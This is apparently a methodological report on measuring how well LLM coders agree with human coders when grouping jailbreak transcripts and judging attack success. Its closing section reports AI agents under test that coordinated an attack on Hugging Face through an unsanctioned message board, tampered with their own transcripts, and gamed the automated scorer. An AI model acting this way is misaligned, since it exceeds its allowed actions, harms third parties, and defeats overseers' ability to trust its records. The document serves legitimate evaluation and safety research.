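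Each run should begin in a new conversation so that the LLM's earlier answers are not in its context, as in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026). In that study, repeated answers were more alike for questions about what data a paper used than for questions that called for evaluation. Stability may also differ between attack methods, so it is worth checking for each one.

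High run-to-run agreement helps explain why LLMs disagree with human coders. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), four LLMs coded the same material twice, and kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.871 to 0.995, higher than between the human coders. Random variation therefore couldn't explain most of the disagreement between LLMs and people. The LLMs' coding must have differed systematically from the human coding, though this doesn't show which was better.

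Counting two blank codes as agreement can inflate agreement figures. In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), LLMs wrote their own codebooks and left roughly a quarter to two fifths of the material uncoded. The paper counted two blanks as agreement. If two runs leave the same 30 of 100 transcripts blank and agree on 49 of the other 70, they agree on 79% of all transcripts but 70% of those they coded.

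The team should compare the human codes with the output its finished pipeline will use. If the pipeline takes the majority code from five runs, the team should test that majority code. If the pipeline runs the LLM once, the team should report the average LLM–human agreement across the test runs, never the highest.

### Comparing the figures

Suppose that, on the same transcripts, kappa is 0.68 between the two human coders, 0.70 between the LLM and the first coder, 0.52 between the LLM and the second, and 0.95 between runs of the LLM. These values suggest that the LLM applies the codebook much as the first coder does, and that the prompt omits some rule the second coder follows. Reporting only the LLM's average agreement with the two coders, 0.61, would hide this difference and make the LLM look slightly worse than a human coder.

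The LLM's agreement with the labels the two coders settled on together is a useful extra figure, but it isn't comparable with the baseline because settled labels are easier to match.

### Open grouping: sorting or judging pairs

In open grouping, a coder has to remember the groups made so far and may treat later transcripts differently from earlier ones. This limits how many transcripts one person can sort. The two people who clustered texts for *HUME* had only 30 texts in each collection. Asking one coder to sort a hundred long transcripts would be ambitious.

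Sorting is still efficient. Someone who sorts 100 transcripts judges 4,950 pairs in about eight hours of reading. Reading transcripts two at a time and deciding whether they use the same method covers only 50 pairs in the same time.

The drawback of sorting is that a small sample contains few transcripts from each of the LLM's groups. If the LLM has divided the 1,000 transcripts into 50 groups of 20, a random 100 will contain about two from each group. The LLM will have put together only about 94 of the 4,950 pairs in the sample, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) will depend heavily on those. Running the LLM again on just the 100 transcripts would produce larger groups relative to the sample, but it would test a different task from the one the LLM does in practice.

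Judging pairs avoids this because the team can choose which pairs people see. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) expresses the ARI in terms of probabilities for randomly drawn pairs, so a weighted sample of pairs is enough to estimate it. The LLM's 50 groups contain 9,500 joined pairs, and the other 490,000 pairs are apart. Suppose people judge 100 pairs of each kind and say "same method" for 70 of the joined pairs and 2 of the separated ones:

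| | Pairs in the collection | Judged "same method" | Estimated pairs people would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM put them together | 9,500 | 70 of 100 | 6,650 |
| LLM kept them apart | 490,000 | 2 of 100 | 9,800 |

The estimated ARI is 0.50. Reversing one of those two judgements on separated pairs would raise it to 0.62. Coders should therefore read mostly separated pairs, especially those that people might well join, such as pairs from groups with similar names. Pairs that people might well join can form a third set with its own weight.

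*ABCDE* (2024), a method for comparing clusterings using human judgements on sampled pairs, uses weights of this kind. The weights can also make up for missing judgements. In an example from *Decomposing the Jaccard Distance and the Jaccard Index in ABCDE* (2024), people judge only 800 of 1,000 sampled pairs, so each judged pair gets a weight of 1.25. This works if the unjudged pairs resemble the judged ones, which is doubtful when people skipped them for being long or confusing.

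Pair judgements may also be inconsistent, as when a person says that transcript A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. They don't show how many groups the person would have made or what the person would have called them. For a first study, having two or three people sort a full set of perhaps 50 transcripts into groups is probably more informative. Pair judgements are better when the LLM makes many small groups.

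### How uncertain the figures are

Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 transcripts and chance agreement is 0.30. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71. Its standard error, the typical error from the luck of the sample, is roughly

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.057

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.60 to 0.83. This treats chance agreement as known exactly. By Krippendorff's thresholds, which he set for alpha, a value at the low end of the interval would mean discarding the data, and a value at the high end would mean relying on them. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would take about 500 transcripts.

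The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are unrelated. If the 100 transcripts came from 20 attackers who each produced five similar ones, coders who disagree about one would probably disagree about the others. If agreement is correlated at 0.5 within each attacker's transcripts, the 100 transcripts provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to 0.52–0.91.

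A bootstrap handles this without anyone guessing the correlation. The software draws 100 transcripts at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, recalculates kappa, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If attackers sent several transcripts each, the software draws attackers instead and includes all of each attacker's transcripts. If the team sampled two sets at different rates, the software draws within each set and keeps the weights. With only a handful of attackers, even this interval will be unreliable.

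When the full set of transcripts has been sorted into groups, the bootstrap should never resample pairs. Moving one of 100 transcripts to another group can change up to 99 pairs, so treating pairs as independent makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

Drawing transcripts with replacement can select the same transcript twice, and both coders then appear to have put it in the same group as its copy. With 100 transcripts in ten equal groups, these false agreements would raise the ARI from 0 to about 0.09, so the software should leave out any pair made of a transcript and its copy.

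*ABCDE* uses the standard error of a weighted mean for sampled pairs. This reflects the uncertainty from which pairs were sampled, but not from whether the same people, or others, would give the same answers again. Bootstrap intervals for two coders have a similar limit, because two other coders might agree more or less.

### Can the LLM stand in for a person?

A team that wants to show that an LLM agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other should decide beforehand how large a loss in kappa it could accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will often find none even if the LLM is much worse. Suppose kappa is 0.70 between people and 0.66 between the LLM and people, and the confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.05 to 0.13. The difference isn't significant, but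 if the largest acceptable loss is 0.10, the study hasn't shown that the LLM is good enough. The bootstrap for this interval should calculate both kappas on each resample, because difficult transcripts tend to lower them together.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the LLM. On each transcript, each one's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same code. The LLM's advantage probability is the share of transcripts on which it scores at least as high as the person. The person's is calculated the same way, so ties count for both.

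For each person, a t-test then checks whether the LLM's probability is higher than the person's probability minus ε, an allowance for the LLM being cheaper. The LLM passes if the result is significant for at least half the people after correction for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose three people and an LLM code 100 transcripts. Against each person, the LLM scores higher on 10, the person scores higher on 18, and they tie on 72. The advantage probabilities are 0.82 for the LLM and 0.90 for the person. The LLM wins against all three people with an ε of 0.2 (p = 0.01 each time) but against none of them with 0.15 (p = 0.09). Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts and 0.15 for skilled annotators because an expert's time costs more, so the same codes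 would justify replacing the three people only if they are experts. The cost argument is fair, but a reader who cares about accuracy needs to see the result for several values of ε. In Calderon and colleagues' own data, nearly every LLM passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05.

Skewed data are a bigger problem for red teams. If 90 of 100 transcripts are role-play and three people code all 100 correctly, an LLM that codes every transcript as role-play without reading it ties with each person on 90 and loses on 10. With an ε of 0.2, it passes comfortably, although its kappa with each person is 0. Something similar happened when Calderon and colleagues tested LLMs on ratings of summaries. Mistral had the highest advantage probability even though its ratings correlated only 0.12 with people's. People had given the top score for one quality 89% of the time,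 and Mistral's scores were similarly skewed. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare categories more weight, and a team should do so if most of its transcripts fall into one category.

An LLM may also pass the test because the people were poor coders, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report agreement among the human coders alongside the result. The test also needs enough codes from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs of texts each, which left the individual tests too weak to be informative, so the paper used the average advantage probability instead.

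*AltRA-Test*, whose authors include all three from the original test, drops the requirement that the same people code everything. Each transcript needs at least three human codes, but they can come from anyone. The software draws a sample of transcripts, takes three human codes for each, and replaces one of them at random with the LLM's. It calculates alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the whole process several hundred times. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so if alpha among people is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56 with the LLM. The LLM passes if at least 95% of the samples stay within their limits.

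Because alpha corrects for chance, the LLM that codes everything as role-play would fail. On a set of images with known answers, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough, but they advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because an LLM that answers at random can then pass. The software draws single items, so a red team with several transcripts per attacker would have to change it to draw attackers instead.

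*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard: replacing a person with an LLM must not lower or raise alpha by more than a set margin. The LLM it tested met this standard on film ratings but not on judgements of political statements. The standard suits researchers who want to preserve the variety of human opinion. A red team that needs one usable code per transcript has little reason to reject an LLM for raising agreement, unless the increase comes from errors that the LLM shares with people, which none of these tests can detect.

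Results also differ between parts of a task. In Calderon and colleagues' study, all the LLMs tested on images of skin lesions passed for colour-related features but struggled with shape. A single pass result for a whole codebook of attack methods could therefore be misleading.

For open grouping, a team could leave out each person in turn and compare the LLM's ARI with the remaining people to the left-out person's ARI with those same people. This extends the same idea, but it needs to be tried on simulated data before anyone treats it as a formal test.

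### Looking at the disagreements

Once the codes are final and the agreement figures are calculated, the coders can discuss their disagreements, starting with a table of which codes they confused. If most disagreements are between role-play and persuasion, the codebook probably needs a rule about characters who make emotional appeals. If the LLM misses escalation that both coders noted at turn seven, the problem may be in its summaries.

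To check individual cases, another reviewer can read the transcript and both codes without knowing which code came from the LLM. *Agreement Is Not Quality* used this kind of blind check, with experts verifying both human and LLM codes. The reviewer should also see some transcripts on which everyone agreed, because any shared errors would be there.

All of this may improve the codebook and the prompt, but once the test transcripts have been used this way, measuring the improved version requires a new sample.

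### Choosing a coefficient and reporting the result

| Question | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| Do two coders choose the same single method? | Kappa, percent agreement and agreement for each category |
| The same, with more coders or missing codes | Alpha |
| Do they record the same set of methods? | Kappa for each method, or alpha with a MASI distance |
| Does the LLM find what trusted human codes contain? | Precision and recall for each method |
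| Do two coders group the same transcripts together? | ARI, with the numbers of groups |
| Has the LLM split or merged people's groups? | Both Wallace indices, or B-cubed precision and recall |
| Do groups match when transcripts can be in several? | Omega index |
| Is the LLM consistent? | The same coefficient, between runs |
| Can the LLM replace a coder? | *AltRA-Test*, or the alternative annotator test with extra weight for rare methods |

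A report of the study should include:

- the collection the transcripts came from, who or what judged the attacks successful, and how many attackers there were
- how the team drew the sample, with any weights
- who the coders were, how they trained, and what they could see while coding
- the codebook, the full prompt, the exact LLM version and its settings, and the number of runs
- the human baseline, the LLM's agreement with each person and its run-to-run agreement, from codes made before any discussion
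- 95% intervals, and whether the bootstrap drew transcripts or attackers
- the number of transcripts in each category or group, and the number that each coder left uncoded
- for a replacement test, the acceptable loss, the reason for choosing it and whether the team chose it before seeing the results
- the table of codes itself, or the list of group assignments, so that readers can calculate a different coefficient

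## What disagreement changes in red-teaming and evaluation results

Errors early in the pipeline can distort the results more than errors in grouping, because a successful attack that the judge misses is left out of every later count, however well the coders agree about the rest.

### Which transcripts reach the grouping

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared an LLM grader with a person. They attacked models protected by up to seven safeguards. The grader judged each distinct response five times, and they used the majority verdict. One author then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdict or knowing which safeguard was in place.

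| Responses | Number | Annotator agreed with the LLM verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's five runs split | 341 | 56% |
| The grader declined to judge and a second LLM decided | 197 | 77% |
| The grader's five runs were unanimous | 80 | 79% |

On the split responses, kappa was 0.01, so the majority verdict was almost useless for predicting the annotator's decision. Unanimous verdicts were a better guide, but the annotator still rejected about one in five. Kappa for the 80 unanimous responses was 0.58. The grader had called half of them successes, so chance agreement was 50% regardless of how the annotator labeled them.

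Most of the LLMs' errors were missed successes. The annotator found 494 successes in the sample and the LLMs found 402. The LLMs missed 152 of the annotator's successes and added 60 that the annotator rejected, for a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.85. Difficult responses are far more common in the sample than in the full collection, so the LLMs probably did better on the full collection.

The kappa of 0.86 among the annotators for *JailMeter* looks much more reassuring, but it measures agreement between people, on a random sample, under a tight definition. An attack counted as successful only if the response completely answered the original harmful question. The set contained no explicit refusals, so those easy cases can't explain the high agreement. People can evidently agree about success when the definition is clear. It is unknown whether they would also agree on responses that an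 LLM grader labels inconsistently, because Alotaibi and Ahmed had only one annotator. Their figures measure that person's consistency, with the same label given again on 93% of 124 responses (kappa 0.80).

The choice of judge can completely change what reaches the grouping. *JailMeter* compares several judges on the same 330 responses, 73 of which people had labelled as successes. The reported percentages imply these counts:

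| Judge | Responses marked as successes | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords followed by Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT, a scoring rubric | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| HarmBench's LLM judge | 112 | 59 | 53 |
| JailbreakRadar's LLM judge | 305 | 72 | 233 |
| *JailMeter* | 74 | 69 | 5 |

(StrongREJECT's percentages fit 314 responses with 70 successes, so it apparently gave no usable verdict on the rest.)

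Depending on the judge, a red team would have between 0 and 305 transcripts to cluster. The judge that found no successes still had an accuracy of 78%, because most of the responses were failures. Some of the variation comes from different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar accepts almost any response related to the question, and *JailMeter* has an advantage because it is scored by its own definition. A newer model doesn't necessarily improve a judge. StrongREJECT's precision and recall fell to zero when it ran on GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini.

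Missed successes are probably spread unevenly across attack methods, because the method shapes the response, and this does more harm than an even spread would. A model that answers inside a story or a piece of code surrounds the harmful content with other material, and *JailMeter* reports that such material misleads LLM judges.

If a method succeeds 20 times and the judge's recall is 0.69, about 14 transcripts remain, one short of the 15 that *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* required for a cluster. At StrongREJECT's recall of 0.26, about five remain. The method then has no cluster of its own, and human coders who read only the remaining transcripts are unlikely to notice the omission. At a recall of 0.26, a method with three successes would disappear 41% of the time, assuming the judge misses each one independently.

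LLM judges also sometimes refuse to give a verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. Their main attack produced 197 of these, and the second LLM judged 152 of those 197 to be successful attacks. Counting refusals to judge as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

False alarms also depend on the attack method. An attacker who rewords a request or splits it into parts can drift from the original question, and the model may then answer something harmless. A judge that checks only whether the model complied will count this as a success, so the group for that method accumulates failed attacks.

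Success rates show very little of the disagreement between judges and humans. *SoK* measures that disagreement by the difference between the judge's and the humans' success rates, alongside Fleiss' kappa, but opposite errors cancel in the difference. Of 2,400 runs of Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack, an annotator checked 584. When they substituted the annotator's labels, 153 failures became successes and 60 successes became failures. The overall success rate rose by about 4 points, but 213 transcripts would have entered or left a grouping of successful transcripts. The 153 additions were roughly 9% of all successes under the new labels.

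A reliability study needs to include some transcripts that the judge rejected, especially those on which the judge's repeated runs disagreed. It should then apply the usual weights to correct its estimates for oversampling these transcripts.

### Counting distinct methods

Red teams often report how many attack methods they found. Two coders can reach the same count with different groups, because splitting a method raises the count and merging two lowers it. Suppose human coders find nine methods. An LLM could also report nine if it split role-play into fictional characters and invented worlds but merged persuasion with false claims of authority.

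A few misplaced transcripts hardly affect the number of attack methods found unless a method loses all its members. A person can sort 200 transcripts rather carelessly and still name every method in them.

Changes over time are the hardest to interpret. A team that switched from StrongREJECT to HarmBench's judge might have 112 transcripts to group instead of 26, and find several new groups even though the attackers had done nothing new. To see whether the attackers' methods have changed, the team would have to run the new judge and the same grouping instructions on the old transcripts, and compare samples of equal size.

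### Removing duplicate reports

When many people attack the same model, the team receives many reports of the same weakness. To avoid reading duplicates, it might group the reports, keep one from each group and close the others. Wrongly joining two reports is then much worse than wrongly separating them, because the team might close the only report of a different weakness.

Say an LLM sorts 100 reports into 20 groups of five. In ten of the groups, all five reports describe the same weakness. In the other ten, four reports share a weakness and the fifth describes one found in no other report, so there are 30 weaknesses in total. If the team keeps one report per group, it loses ten of the 30 weaknesses, whichever reports it keeps, even though the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the LLM's grouping and the correct one is 0.88.

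In the reverse case, the 100 reports describe 20 weaknesses, five reports for each, and the LLM splits off one report from each of ten groups. The ARI is again 0.88, but the team only has to read ten extra reports. The useful figure is the share of the pairs grouped by the LLM that people would also group, which is 0.80 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Groups based on attack method are usually too coarse to identify duplicate reports. Two role-play attacks may work for different reasons, so a fix for one may not stop the other. Before closing a report as a duplicate, reviewers should check that the fix for the report they are keeping also stops the attack in the one they are closing.

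A grader could count one exact copy of an attack as a success and another as a failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader changed its verdict on success in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of repeated calls on the same prompt. They avoided this inconsistency by giving identical responses a single verdict.

### Comparing how common a method is

Suppose an LLM reports role-play in 30% of the successful attacks on a model. Its sensitivity, the share of true role-play transcripts that it marks, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of other transcripts that it correctly leaves unmarked, is 0.95. The reported share combines the cases it finds with its false alarms:

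reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.33.

In 1,000 transcripts, about 333 use role-play. The LLM finds about 267 of them, misses about 67, and wrongly marks 33 others as role-play. It is wrong about 100 transcripts, but the errors partly cancel, so the reported share of role-play is only about three percentage points too low.

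If the LLM makes errors at the same rates on a second model's transcripts, the correction widens the gap between the models without changing which has the higher share. The second model's reported share of 15% becomes 13%, and the difference between the models grows from 15 points to 20.

Error rates that differ between models are more dangerous. If the second model resists for longer, the conversations run to more turns, and the LLM's sensitivity may drop to 0.60. If role-play is just as common there, at one third, the LLM will report 23%. A reader would conclude that role-play is less of a problem for the second model, when the LLM had overlooked more of it. The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, because an agreement figure pooled over both wouldn't reveal the difference.

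The accuracy of the correction also depends on the human-coded sample. With 50 human-coded cases of role-play, a sensitivity of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91, so the corrected share could be from 29% to 39% even if the specificity is known exactly. The calculation also treats the human codes as correct, which is a strong assumption for a tactic like reciprocity, where the two people coding fraud reports reached a kappa of only 0.49.

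Correcting the reported share for the LLM's errors stops being useful when a method is rare. If 1% of transcripts use a method, an LLM with the same error rates will report it in 5.75%, and about six out of seven of those reports will be false alarms. A slightly lower reported share, such as 4%, gives a negative corrected share. For rare methods, it is better for someone to read every transcript the LLM marked and search separately for cases it missed.

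### Choosing which weakness to fix

An engineer who can fix only one weakness needs to know which type of attack is most common. Suppose human coders assign 300 of 1,000 transcripts to role-play and 280 to persuasion. The LLM assigns 30 of those role-play transcripts to persuasion and agrees with the coders on all the others. Agreement is 97%, but persuasion is now the most common type in the LLM's results, by 310 to 270.

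Confusing role-play with persuasion does no harm if the same additional training would address both. If role-play needs a change to the model and persuasion needs a change to the rules for checking users' claims, the team will start on the wrong repair. It therefore makes sense to spend human coding time on confusions between highly ranked methods that need different repairs.

The size of a group is also a poor guide to how vulnerable the model is, because attackers try some methods more often than others. A success rate for each method is better, but it requires coding the failed attempts too, and the judge's errors can reverse the ranking of methods. If the true success rates are 20% for role-play and 25% for obfuscation, but the judge recognises 90% of role-play successes and only 60% of obfuscation successes, the measured rates are 18% and 15%.

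Large differences remain despite this sort of noise. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on their main target model, a guard model (a separate LLM that screens requests and responses) cut the main attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. Using the annotator's labels raised the rates by at most 0.06, so the guard model clearly worked. The success rates with the other six safeguards ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Label changes of up to 0.06 could easily reorder some of them, so a team would need better labels before choosing among those six.

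### A method that appears three times

Suppose 3 of 1,000 transcripts use a method nobody has seen before. Human coders put those three in their own group and sort the rest into role-play (597) and persuasion (400). The LLM puts the three with role-play and groups the rest as the coders did. Agreement is 99.7%, and both kappa and the ARI are 0.99. But if the team ran the clustering to discover new methods, the clustering failed, because it missed the only one in the data.

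The usual reliability study probably wouldn't detect a disagreement over three transcripts in 1,000. A random sample of 100 has a 27% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 630 transcripts, so they might as well read all 1,000.

Finding rare methods takes a deliberate search. People can read the transcripts that lie farthest from their group's centre, or those that the clustering left ungrouped. They can also use a separate LLM prompt to identify what each transcript contains that the rest of its group doesn't. Both approaches may miss a new method aimed at a familiar subject, because its transcript may sit in the middle of a group.

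A team can test how well its pipeline discovers new attack methods by planting transcripts. It could take ten known methods that don't occur in the collection, add three transcripts of each, and count how many of the ten the pipeline puts in separate groups or flags as unusual. This count measures the pipeline's ability to discover methods better than any of the agreement coefficients do. It may still overestimate that ability, because the known methods are probably in the LLM's training data and a new one would not be.

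### METR's analysis of agent transcripts

A large investigation in August 2026 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into several of these problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation, which examined an incident from the previous month. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had set up an unsanctioned message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The transcripts did not come from red-teaming, but the investigators also relied on an LLM to find and label behaviour in more text than people could read.

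The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, including twelve sweeps of the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour. The investigators spot-checked its work by reading selected passages, most of them picked by the LLM and some chosen at random. Reading the passages an LLM has picked is a good way to catch false alarms, but it can't show how much the LLM missed.

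After the LLM searched for agents that had tampered with their own transcripts, follow-up analysis identified at least 96 successful cases, about 7% of the collection. The search missed several cases the investigators already knew about, so they expect the true figure to be somewhat higher. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering entirely.

The classifier also had trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so Wijk and colleagues combined the two categories in their chart. The combined total is more trustworthy than separate figures would have been, but it doesn't show how the agents divided their effort between the two.

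The choice of transcripts also affected the findings. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the set was missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts until their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a much more complete set. They then had an LLM trace 100 random messages in the larger set. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

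Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say nobody could have done the work by hand in the six days they had.

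The strongest checks were on questions with a definite answer. The investigators reconstructed when each action took place, and their times were within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Similar evidence for the behaviour labels would require people to code a random sample of the material, including parts that no sweep had marked. The transcripts are too long to double-code in full, so the sample would have to consist of passages, and a plan that an agent pursued over several days might not be recognisable from any single passage.
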